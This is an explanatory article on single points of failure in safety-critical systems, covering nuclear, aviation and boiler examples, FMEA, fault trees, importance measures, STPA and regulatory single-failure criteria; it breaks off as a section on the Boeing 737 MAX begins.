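# Single points of failure in safety-critical control systems, event reporting and AI infrastructure

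## What a single point of failure is

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the country after a newly installed router in Arkansas set off a flood of messages that made radar and radio links unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. Controllers had backup lines, but the problem sometimes affected those too, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

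A single point of failure is a component or shared service whose failure alone makes a system lose a required function. These are easy to find in a system with no spares, because every part it needs to do its job is a single point of failure. They are harder to find once designers add redundancy, which is having more than one way to perform the same function, because two paths that look separate on a drawing may depend on the same cable or software.

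The question matters most in control systems, which keep a process within limits or bring it to a safe state. Much of their work is ordinary regulation, but some tasks, such as shutting down a reactor, must succeed to prevent or limit harm. These tasks are called safety functions.

### The control loop

In a factory steam boiler, a burner heats a drum of water, which has to cover the heated metal to keep it from overheating. A sensor measures the water level. Logic, now usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the level the operator has set. An actuator, here a motor on the feedwater valve, turns the result into a physical change by letting in more or less water. The sensor then measures the new level, which closes the loop.

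The loop also needs electric power, a network to carry the signals, and an operator who watches the alarms and can work the valve by hand. These are easy to leave off the drawing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the field's standard vocabulary, places power, cooling and communication links outside the system, in its infrastructure. That definition is reasonable, but an analyst who examines only what is inside the system will miss the power supply.

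A loop can fail in different ways. If the valve motor loses power, the valve stays where it is and the boiler loses the loop's function. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, every part keeps running, but the logic wrongly closes the valve while the drum empties. If a congested network delays the command by a few minutes, the valve opens by the right amount but too late to keep the metal covered. Avižienis and colleagues call these halt, content and timing failures respectively, and have a separate category for erratic output. They also distinguish failures that the system signals to its users from those it does not. The stuck sensor is the worst case in this respect, because the operator sees a normal reading.

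Whether a backup helps depends on how a part fails. A second valve motor helps when the first one stops, but not when a stuck sensor drives both motors the wrong way. The sensor can therefore be a single point of failure even if everything downstream of it has a spare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* addresses different kinds of failure separately. One criterion covers a protection system that loses power, and another covers the accidental withdrawal of control rods, which is a wrong action. A third sets a deadline, requiring one of the circuits from the grid to be available within a few seconds after a loss of coolant.

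### Fault, failure and cascade

Give the boiler two feedwater pumps, one running and one on standby, each able to supply the drum alone. A contact in the standby pump's starter has corroded. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues the corrosion is a fault, the cause of a possible failure, and a failure is the event in which the service that a component delivers departs from correct service. Between the two they put the error, a wrong internal state that may or may not ever reach the outside. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. (The FAA's administrator reached for the same word after the ground stop, when he told Congress of "a dormant vulnerability" in the design of the network, as Scripps News reported.)

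A latent failure stays hidden until someone tests the component or needs it. For example, if a boiler's standby pump cannot start but nobody has needed it for months, everyone on the site may still believe the boiler has two working pumps when it has only one.

Then a bearing in the running pump seizes and the pump fails. For the feedwater system as a whole, that failure is a fault, which the system might still survive. In general, a failure at one level is a fault at the level above. Here the standby pump, which had already failed, does not start, so the water supply stops. Neither of these two independent failures would have stopped it alone.

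In a variation of this example, the starter works, but a fitter fills both pumps with the wrong oil on the same afternoon, and both bearings seize within the same day. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant components fail from one cause rather than from each other's failure.

In a cascade, by contrast, the first failure causes the next. The bearing seizes, the motor draws too much current, and the main breaker of the electrical cabinet opens. The cabinet also feeds the standby pump and the level controller, so they stop too. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general mechanism: when component A stops delivering correct service to component B, A's failure is an external fault for B, and B may fail too.

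The cabinet is a single point of failure because both pumps depend on it. A careful reader can find it in the wiring diagram, but no diagram shows the oil. Diversity, which is redundancy built from different designs, would have helped with the oil. A steam-driven pump with its own lubricant might have kept running despite what the fitter did.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a cascade as one failure, because its definition of a single failure includes all the further failures that a single occurrence produces. A designer must therefore assume the initial failure, trace everything that fails as a result, and show that the safety function survives. In practice, an analyst can trace only the known consequences. The NRC acknowledges this limit in *Non-Random Failures*, an entry in its list of generic safety concerns, which names kinds of multiple failure whose consequences and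 probabilities analysts cannot use the single-failure rule to predict. These include failures of identical parts in identical conditions, failures of sensors that serve both control and protection, and "domino" sequences.

### Function and boundary

Calling something a single point of failure is incomplete without specifying which function the system loses when it fails and where the system's boundary lies.

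The boiler also has a low-water switch that cuts off the burner when the drum runs low. If the switch loses power, a spring opens its contacts and the burner goes out, which leaves the factory without steam but keeps the boiler safe. If the contacts weld shut, the factory gets its steam as usual, perhaps for years, but the boiler has lost its last protection.

Nuclear operators also define single points of failure by their effect on production. *A New Tool to Address ‘Single Point Vulnerabilities’* (2019), an article in EPRI Journal, a magazine of the electricity industry's research institute, defines a single point vulnerability as a component whose failure can trip the reactor or turbine and take the plant offline. About 1% of the components in plants built in the twentieth century meet this definition, most of them on the turbine and generator side. For example, a relay whose setting drifts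 too low can trip the generator and then the turbine. The losses are in electricity and money. EPRI (2025) cites a member that lost an estimated 1.1 million megawatt-hours of generation to such events in one year.

A safety regulator lists different components. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines a reactor's "basic components" as the parts necessary to keep the coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit serious accidents. This list includes an emergency pump that generates no electricity and stands idle for its whole life, but would not ordinarily include the drifting generator relay. Some definitions cover both power generation and safety. NEI's *Critical Component Reduction*, a bulletin from the American nuclear trade association, calls a component critical if its failure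 trips the reactor, cuts power by more than 20%, or causes the complete loss of a critical safety function.

The two functions can conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants protection systems to fail into a safe state when they lose power, which for a reactor normally means shutdown. Good protective equipment can therefore interrupt production, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* names spurious trips of the reactor protection system as something to reduce if a plant is to stay online. Air traffic control also serves both functions. On 13 November the FAA lost the ability to let flights depart, but controllers used the remaining radio and radar to land the nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

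Whether a component is a single point of failure depends as much on where the system's boundary is drawn as on the function being considered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires two physically independent circuits from the grid to a nuclear plant, but allows both to share a single switchyard. That switchyard is a single point of failure for the grid supply, but not for the safety equipment's power supply as a whole, because the plant must also have an on-site supply that can power the equipment without the grid. The regulator has chosen the wider boundary, which is defensible but relies heavily on the on-site batteries and generators.

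A plant's single points of failure change over time. EPRI points out that modifications to a plant add some and remove others. A repair can also create one temporarily. While one of a boiler's two pumps is being repaired, the other is a single point of failure.

Avižienis and colleagues describe the dependence of system A on system B as a scale from complete independence to total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail. A system depends totally on a single point of failure, but most dependencies are weaker. They define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or unwilling where A has no alternative to B.

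### Availability in series and in parallel

Two formulas show why engineers take so much care over shared parts. Both use availability, the fraction of time for which a service works. Availability differs from reliability, which concerns unbroken service. For example, a network link that drops out for one second in every minute is available 98.3% of the time but never runs for a whole minute without failing.

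Components are in series when the system needs all of them. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

A(series) = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

If a system needs two parts that fail independently and are each available 99% of the time, its availability is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. One such part is down for about 88 hours a year, and the two-part system for about 174. A system that needs ten such parts is available 90.4% of the time and down for about five weeks a year.

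Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system is then down only while all of them are down together, so it is the unavailabilities that multiply:

1 − A(parallel) = (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aₙ)

If two parts are each available 99% of the time, fail independently, and can each do the job alone, the chance that both are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The pair is therefore available 99.99% of the time and down for about 53 minutes a year.

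The calculated gain is so large that almost any target seems within reach, but such results should not be believed. Avižienis and colleagues mention the Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project whose first specification allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes. By the formula, three parallel parts, each only 99% available, would meet the relaxed limit with 32 seconds of outage a year, and four would easily meet the original one. The project ended as a complete development failure, for reasons that had more to do with managing a very large software system than with the number of spares, but the arithmetic would have been doubtful even if the project had succeeded.

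The calculated availability of a redundant pair is doubtful because the parallel formula holds only if the parts fail independently. If two parts that are each available 99% of the time always fail together, the pair is down for 88 hours a year instead of the calculated 53 minutes, which is a hundred times longer. The same two parts in series are down for between 88 and 175 hours a year however their failures are related, so wrongly assuming independence puts the estimate off by a factor of two at most. Mistakes about shared causes therefore matter most in the calculations for redundant systems, which are the ones people rely on for reassurance.

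A shared component can sharply limit the gain from redundancy even when nothing else is wrong. Suppose the boiler's two pumps are each available 99% of the time, and the cabinet that feeds both is available 99.9% of the time. The pumps are in parallel with each other and in series with the cabinet, so the system's availability is 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 99.89%, which means 9.6 hours of outage a year. The cabinet accounts for nearly all of it. A third pump would reduce the outage to about 8.8 hours, and increasing the number to ten would leave it at about 8.8. Money would be better spent on a second cabinet than on more pumps.

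For a standby component, availability is also the chance that it works when needed, provided that the event that creates the need does not also disable the component. This condition often fails in emergencies. For example, a flood that cuts off grid power may also reach the backup generators.

### Why event reports matter

This reasoning starts from a list of dependencies, and designers can list only the ones they know about. The rest come to light when something breaks, which is the main reason to keep event reports, the structured accounts of failures and near misses that operators send to a regulator or a shared database under stated criteria. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria covers events in which a single cause could have disabled several trains or channels (the complete, supposedly independent paths that perform a safety function or supply a signal). It excludes shared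 dependencies that are a natural or expected consequence of the approved design, so operators report only the unexpected ones. *Identification of Common Cause Initiating Events Using the NEA IRS Database* (2007), a report from the Swedish nuclear regulator SKI, describes a search of international incident reports from 1980 to 2006 for single causes with effects across redundant systems. It notes that past events of this kind often involved support and electrical systems. How much designers miss is hard to measure, but according to the EPRI Journal, previously unrecognised single points caused half of the 38 emergency reactor shutdowns in the United States in 2017, after the industry had spent years looking for them. Single points that are already known can still cause shutdowns. *Management of Single Point Vulnerabilities based on Failure Analyses* (Lee and Na, 2016) lists 51 plant trips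 at the Korean nuclear operator KHNP between 2009 and 2016, about half of which came from components that the company had already registered as single points.

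## How engineers find single points of failure

Engineers search for single points of failure from two directions. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start with a component and work out how its failure would affect the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with a system failure and work back to its possible causes.

An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, A and B, either of which can do the whole job. A controller, C, starts them when the temperature rises, and one power bus, P, powers both. The system loses cooling if C fails, if P fails, or if both pumps fail, so C and P are single points of failure. They are easy to spot in this example, but a power plant has thousands of components, too many for anyone to find its single points of failure just by looking.

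### Failure modes and effects analysis

Most histories trace this method to a 1949 US military procedure. The Society of Automotive Engineers published an aerospace version in 1967. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced separate standards for ships and aircraft. The department cancelled its standard in 1998, but military and space programmes still use it widely.

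NASA came to rely on failure modes and effects analysis partly because the method needs no probabilities. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from calculating risks until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and in the meantime it used failure modes and effects analysis instead.

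The analyst first writes down what the system must do and what would count as failure, and draws block diagrams showing which parts depend on which. The analyst then fills in a worksheet with a row for each way a component can fail, called a failure mode. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist to help the analyst identify specific failure modes. A component may operate too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop on time, lose its output, or deliver a degraded output.

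Premature operation is easy to overlook. NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists* (1995) describes a case from Spacelab, a laboratory carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. Spacelab's pointing system had a circuit to jettison it in an emergency, and a short in the arming switch could have fired all four explosive initiators prematurely.

For each failure mode, the analyst traces the effect on the component itself, on the next level up and on the whole system. The analyst also records how operators would find out and whether anything compensates for the failure, and rates its severity by the worst outcome it could lead to. The Department of Defense uses four categories, from I (catastrophic, meaning death or loss of the weapon system) to IV (minor, meaning an unscheduled repair). If a loss of cooling could kill someone, part of the worksheet for the example might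 look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the system | How operators find out | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not start | No flow from A | None while B works | Monthly test | IV |
| Controller C | Sends no start signal | Both pumps stay idle | Cooling lost | High-temperature alarm | I |
| Controller C | Starts pumps without need | Pumps run | Extra wear | Flow reading | IV |
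| Power bus P | Loses voltage | Neither pump has power | Cooling lost | Voltage alarm | I |

The single points of failure are the components in the two rows rated I. The Department of Defense calls them single failure points and requires a separate list of them, with the reason for keeping any that the designers did not eliminate.

Pump A's row looks harmless because the analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system. The standard modifies this rule in two cases. If operators cannot detect a failure, the analyst must add a second failure and trace their combined effect. For a safety or backup item, the analyst must also assume that the emergency requiring it has occurred. Otherwise, a controller's failure to send a start signal would seem to have no effect, because the pumps aren't needed in normal operation.

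Criticality analysis, an optional second stage, ranks the failure modes by severity and probability together. According to the standard's foreword, the most common criticism of the whole process is that it does little to improve designs, mainly because analysts do it too late and in isolation from the designers. This criticism was still current three decades later, when the Aerospace Corporation's *Space Vehicle Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (2009) noted that American space programmes had been surprised by single-point failures discovered only during testing or in orbit.

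### NASA's critical items list

NASA engineers put a component from the worksheet on a critical items list if one of its failure modes could kill someone or cause the loss of the vehicle or mission. NASA's general policy is to remove single points of failure from a design unless technology, operations or cost prevents it. To keep one, engineers must write a rationale that covers design margins, tests, inspections, the component's failure history, and any flight rules or crew procedures that would reduce the risk. For ground equipment, NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of GSE Critical Items* (1996) also requires an approved waiver.

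The list rates a failure that could kill as criticality 1 if it is a single point of failure, or 1R if there is a backup. The *SRB Critical Items List* (Hoskins and Finnegan, 2001) gives a 1R rating to the fuel isolation valves in the steering system of the shuttle's boosters. If the valves fail to stay open during the boost phase, there are only seconds to react. The possible causes listed are an electrical open circuit, a loose connector, a failed solenoid and contamination.

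A 1R rating assumes that the backup works. During a routine review of the shuttle's redesigned rocket motor, engineers re-examined two nozzle joints that had this rating because each had a secondary seal. The specifications allowed defects up to 0.050 inches deep in the secondary sealing surface, whereas in the primary seal technicians had to rework a defect of only 0.003 inches. The reviewers concluded that the secondary seal, with a surface that rough, did not count as a backup and that the joints should be rated criticality 1. The second seal was on the drawing and in the motor, so engineers could find the problem only by checking its specification.

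The results also depend on who fills in the worksheet. After the Challenger accident, NASA had McDonnell Douglas repeat the analysis of the shuttle orbiter from the beginning. The company's *Independent Orbiter Assessment* describes how its engineers did their own analysis without NASA's existing results before comparing the two.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree begins with the event the analyst wants to prevent, called the top event. The analyst works down through its immediate causes and joins them with gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while for an OR gate one input is enough. The branches end in basic events, such as a pump failure, which the analyst does not break down further.

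Starting from the top event limits the work because the analyst considers only failures that contribute to it. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts needed only three fault trees, covering three kinds of unwanted launch or ignition, to get a complete overview of the complex Minuteman nuclear missile system.

The top event in the example is the loss of cooling. It occurs if path A delivers no water AND path B delivers no water. Path A delivers none if pump A fails OR the bus fails OR the controller fails, and path B depends on the same bus and controller. With a plus sign for OR, and letters side by side for AND, the tree becomes:

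Top = (A + P + C)(B + P + C)

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine terms:

Top = AB + AP + AC + PB + PP + PC + CB + CP + CC

Two rules of Boolean algebra shorten this. An event combined with itself is the same event, so PP is P. And if P alone is enough to lose cooling, the combination of A and P adds nothing, so P absorbs every longer term that contains it. The same goes for C. What remains is:

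Top = C + P + AB

Each of these three terms is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is just enough to make the system fail. The set {A, B} has two members, but {C} and {P} have one each, which makes them single points of failure. The original expression looked like two separate paths joined by an AND gate, and reducing it shows that C and P are common to both.

Suppose that each pump has a 0.01 chance of being out of action when the system needs it, and that the figure is 0.0001 for the controller and 0.00005 for the bus. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds the results:

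0.0001 + 0.00005 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00025

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together. The exact answer is 0.00024998. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the shortcut accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

The two single points account for 60% of the risk, although each is at least 100 times less likely to fail than a pump. An analyst who overlooked that both paths share these points would give each path a failure probability of about 0.01015 and square it to get about 0.0001, less than half the correct figure. The correct figure is itself valid only if the pumps fail independently, which real pumps may not do.

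The pumps' figure of 0.01 depends on how often they are tested as well as how well they were built. A standby pump can fail at any time between two tests, and the failure goes undetected until the next test, on average for half the interval. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore estimate unavailability as half the failure rate times the test interval. A pump that fails about once in 50 months and is tested monthly is unavailable 1% of the time. If the operator tests every two months instead, unavailability rises to 2%, the pair contributes 0.0004, and the total more than doubles to 0.00055. The single points' share of the total falls from 60% to 27%, although their own failure probabilities have not changed.

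Fault trees for real plants are much larger. Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconesea (2024), in *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, modeled an imaginary reactor based on several real ones and obtained 36,000 minimal cut sets for core damage. Some trees have produced more than a million. To keep the number manageable, software usually discards cut sets below a chosen probability.

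### Ranking the components

Knowing the cut sets does not settle which components deserve money and attention. Engineers rank them with importance measures, three of which are common:

- Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event when the component has failed, minus its probability when the component works. It measures how much the system depends on the component, however reliable the component itself may be.
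- Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component.
- Risk achievement worth is the probability of the top event when the component has certainly failed, divided by its normal probability.

If C has failed, the system is certain to lose cooling, so C's risk achievement worth is 1 / 0.00025, or 4,000. If pump A has failed, the system still has pump B, and the probability of losing cooling is 0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.01, or 0.01015. That is about 41 times the normal figure. The results for the example are:

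| Component | Chance of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller C | 0.0001 | about 1 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Power bus P | 0.00005 | about 1 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Pump A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | 41 |
| Pump B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | 41 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because both pumps belong to the same cut set.)

The controller and pump A each contribute to 40% of the risk, so making either one perfect would reduce the risk by the same amount. But operators can manage with a broken pump for a while, whereas a broken controller leaves them with no cooling at all. The bus ranks last by Fussell-Vesely importance, so an engineer who used only that measure would attend to both pumps first. Risk achievement worth identifies the bus as a single point of failure, because every single point of failure for a given top event has the highest possible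 value, no matter how rarely it fails.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the risk. The events' importances tend to fall into groups that differ by factors of ten or more, so rough failure data are often enough to sort events into these groups.

Importance measures rate components one at a time. Blanchard and colleagues instead look for the smallest group of failures that engineers would have to prevent to block every minimal cut set. In the cooling system, that group is C, P and either pump. A stricter standard is to prevent at least two failures in every cut set, so that each cut set stays blocked even if one prevention fails. A cut set with only one member cannot meet this standard. Blanchard and colleagues applied it to core damage but had to relax it for lost electricity generation, because some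 of the systems that keep a plant generating are known to contain single points of failure.

### How nuclear operators search

Nuclear operators have done much work to find the single point vulnerabilities that can trip a plant. These make up only about 1% of components, but the list for a large plant is still long.

*Initiatives to Enhance Generation Safety of Paks NPP* (Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for single points of failure at a Hungarian nuclear plant whose four reactors have run for about forty years. The search combines three methods. A panel of specialists goes through the plant component by component, much as in failure modes and effects analysis. Analysts also reviewed ten years of trips and rebuilt the plant's risk model to list one-member cut sets, which are single failures sufficient to cause the event being modelled.

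The ten years of trips yielded 22 single point vulnerabilities, all electrical or control components. The models yielded 469 candidates: 241 cables, 220 contact output devices and 8 transmitters. The gap suggests that a plant can run for a decade without most of its single points causing a trip. The gap may be somewhat inflated, since the 469 are potential vulnerabilities that an expert panel should still screen. But 304 of them came from a detailed model of just the main condensate system, so models of other systems may well add more.

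A plant's existing safety risk model usually can't provide such a list, because it treats a trip as a single starting event and follows what happens to the reactor afterwards, without breaking the trip down into the components that could cause it. It also leaves out many turbine-side systems. The analysts at Paks therefore built new fault trees, each with the loss of one normal function as its top event, and joined them with OR gates.

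They also looked for components that become single points of failure only during maintenance. To find these, the analyst sets the event for the equipment under repair to "true" and solves the tree again. In the cooling example, setting A to true reduces the term AB to B, which adds pump B to the list with the controller and the bus. Two of the 22 vulnerabilities from past trips at Paks depended on the state of the plant in this way.

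Engineers can also check other plants' lists. EPRI runs a shared database in which operators can compare their vulnerabilities with those of plants of similar design. If one plant lists a component that a similar plant does not, the second plant has either missed it or already eliminated it, and either possibility is a good reason for the two to talk. The EPRI Journal credits the industry's focus on these vulnerabilities with a fall in American emergency shutdowns from 77 in 2010 to 38 in 2017. The timing fits, but the article was announcing EPRI's own tool and did not consider other explanations. EPRI also says that many plants it has dealt with never built a solid programme, or built one and then stopped using it effectively.

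After engineers find a vulnerability, they can add a second component or monitor the existing one more closely. Idaho National Laboratory lists redundant feedwater controls among the changes that could reduce reactor trips. For many components, the practical choice is extra inspection and a spare part in the warehouse.

### What component analyses miss

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues warn in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that a decision based on a grossly wrong model of a system will be grossly wrong too. When engineers search for single points of failure, the most common error in the model is leaving out something that the redundant parts share.

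Suppose that both pumps in the example draw from one tank through a valve, V. The analysts left V out of the fault tree because it is always supposed to be open, but there is a 0.001 chance that someone has left it shut after maintenance. The probability of losing cooling is then 0.00125, five times the calculated figure, even though the original arithmetic was correct. The valve accounts for 80% of that probability, and the controller's share drops from 40% to 8%.

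Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, give the general form. If A′ and B′ are the pumps' own failures, and V can disable either pump, then:

AB = (A′ + V)(B′ + V) = A′B′ + V

A cut set that seemed to need two failures now needs only one, and so would a cut set of five failures if V could cause all five. Youngblood and colleagues write that much of the work of risk analysis is searching for such links, such as a shared power supply, a harsh environment or the same design error in several components. Analysts have to find these links themselves, because the algebra accounts correctly only for the ones they already know about.

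Software fits awkwardly into any method based on failure rates, and the Department of Defense excluded it from the 1980 standard. A bearing wears out at some average rate, but a program with a mistaken specification does the same wrong thing every time the relevant conditions arise. This is not a failure in the worksheet's sense, because the program is doing what its designers specified.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 without any component breaking. The review board concluded that the most likely cause was a false touchdown signal, which sensors in the landing legs could produce when the legs unfolded high above the surface. The software would have kept that signal and shut off the engines when it began checking for a landing at a height of 40 metres. Sensors of that type were known to produce such signals, but the software met its written requirements, which did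 not include ignoring them.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. She treats safety as a problem of control. Working components, software and people can together let a system enter a dangerous state.

The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards, the system states that could lead to them. The next step is to draw who or what controls what, including human operators and managers, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. The analyst then takes each command in turn and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas, in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), distinguish four types of unsafe control action. For the cooling controller they might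 be:

- The controller does not give a necessary command. The temperature rises and no pump starts.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. It starts pump A while a technician has the casing open.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It starts a pump before the valve that supplies it has opened.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it too long. It runs the pumps for ten minutes when the metal needs thirty to cool.

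Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The pumps might stop after ten minutes because a timer broke. They might also stop because the temperature sensor sits in the stream of cold water, where it accurately measures the temperature in the wrong place. A fault tree could include the second cause only if someone had already thought of it, and that cause would have no failure rate.

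The four types overlap a good deal with the Department of Defense's 1980 checklist, which also covers operating too early, not starting and not stopping. The main difference is that analysts apply the 1980 checklist to components that malfunction, while in STPA they ask the same questions about every command, including commands from a controller that is working perfectly. In STPA, the answers depend on what the rest of the system is doing at the time.

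Evidence on how much System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) adds to traditional methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas, its leading advocates, report that in comparisons STPA found everything the other methods found and many more scenarios, often involving software or no failure at all. Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Their study covers only one system, but it suggests that a careful analyst can find more with FMEA than its critics allow, particularly when the worksheet covers functions as well as hardware.

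STPA also produces no probabilities. It can reveal that the controller might stop the pumps too soon, but not whether fixing this deserves more money than a second power bus. To decide that, an engineer still needs a fault tree or something like it. Fault trees can include wrong commands too. To represent cyberattacks on their model reactor, Blanchard and colleagues added about 450 events to its fault tree in which a circuit breaker opens, closes or stays put when it should not. They had no sensible way to estimate the probability of an attack, so they gave each event a probability of 1. The number of minimal cut sets rose from 36,000 to 7.5 million.

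## What safety rules require when one failure is enough

Engineers do not always have to remove a single point of failure they find. NASA's engineers can keep one if they justify it in writing, and nuclear operators keep many that can only interrupt generation. Where lives depend on a function, regulators set the rules, which differ considerably by industry. A reactor's safety systems must keep working after any single failure. No single failure on an airliner may be catastrophic. Carmakers must keep the share of dangerous single faults below a limit, and grid planners must study certain single failures and fix some of the problems they find.

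### The nuclear single-failure criterion

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria, no single failure may cost a safety system its function. IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers, gives a fuller version for electrical and control equipment in its standard 603. The safety systems must do everything an accident requires of them despite:

- any one detectable failure, together with every failure that analysts have identified but that testing cannot detect
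- all failures that the single failure causes
- all failures and false actuations that cause the accident or result from it

The single-failure criterion is much stricter than its name suggests because analysts must assume undetectable failures in addition to the single failure. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and the monthly test of pump B bypasses one contact in its starting circuit. The analyst must assume that this contact has already failed, and then add the single failure, which could be pump A. Nothing is left to cool the reactor, so the design does not meet the criterion. If engineers change the test to exercise the contact, the same two pumps can pass. IEEE's *Application of the Single-Failure Criterion to Nuclear Power Generating Station Safety Systems* (2014) has an annex of examples of undetectable failures.

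In 2024 IEEE issued a guide under the same title as the 2014 standard. The clearest change is that the new document offers guidance rather than setting requirements. It refers readers to clause 5.1 of standard 603 for the single-failure criterion itself. The criterion remains legally binding because the NRC incorporates versions of standard 603 into its regulations. Which version a plant must follow depends partly on when it was licensed.

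Sensors that serve both control and protection must meet an additional requirement. If such a sensor fails, it can cause a disturbance that the protection system must handle and also disable one of that system's channels. The remaining channels must still satisfy all the redundancy requirements. For example, if a reactor has three channels and shutdown needs two of them to agree, losing a shared sensor leaves two channels, and one more failure leaves too few. With four channels, two would remain after both failures, which is enough.

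The treatment of passive components is less settled. A passive component, such as a pipe or cable, does its job without moving or changing state, unlike an active one, such as a pump. Designers must assume that passive components in electrical systems can fail. For fluid systems, the commission's text has listed the conditions for assuming such failures as "under development" since the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), a standard meant to fill the gap, is now inactive. In a 1977 paper, the commission's staff wrote that analysts in practice assumed a pump or valve seal might leak a day or more after an accident, but did not assume an additional pipe break.

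The distinction between active and passive failures matters more in newer reactors that cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation, because they have fewer pumps to count as active. The NRC's *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132*, a memorandum on these designs, covers eight policy subjects, including the definition of passive failure. Check valves have no motor and open and close with the flow, but they can still stick. The NRC staff decided to treat most of the check valves in these designs as active components.

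### Aircraft

In aviation, the required protection depends on how bad the outcome would be. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the American rules for large aircraft, defines three grades of serious failure condition. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance issued with it, gives a probability for each:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
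|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if rare enough |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or death or serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Yes, if rare enough |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion | No |

The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, and designers must assume that any one element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The nuclear criteria, by contrast, still list simultaneous failures from a shared flaw among the matters that need more work.

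There are some exceptions. Separate rules cover burst engine rotors and debris from propellers. A manufacturer may also disregard a failure if any experienced person would be certain that it could not happen, but may not use a probability calculation to justify this.

The 2024 revision's main addition concerns latent failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one hidden and one obvious. Nobody checks for the hidden failure, so a tenth of the fleet has it. The obvious failure has a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per flight hour. The average probability of catastrophe per flight hour is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹, which meets the target in the table even though a tenth of the fleet is flying with a single point of failure.

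Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or else minimise how long they can last, unless the system would still meet its safety targets with the latent failure present. If a catastrophe could result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical
- once a latent failure is present, the average probability of the catastrophe is still no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour
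- the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000

The fleet in the example misses the last of these limits by a factor of 100. A part that fails unseen once in a million hours would need a check at least every 1,000 hours to meet that limit. The active failure could then have a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the active failure's rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, the part would need a check at least every 100 hours.

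The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that this would include failures dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA kept the limit in the rule only for the two-failure case and moved the general limit into its guidance as one way to comply. This change brought the rule closer to the European one, which has addressed latent failures since January 2020. The FAA rule applies to manufacturers seeking certification, so most planes now in service were approved without it.

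### The Boeing 737 MAX

The ban covers only catastrophic conditions, so a single point of failure can pass an assessment if the manufacturer rates its effects as less severe. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

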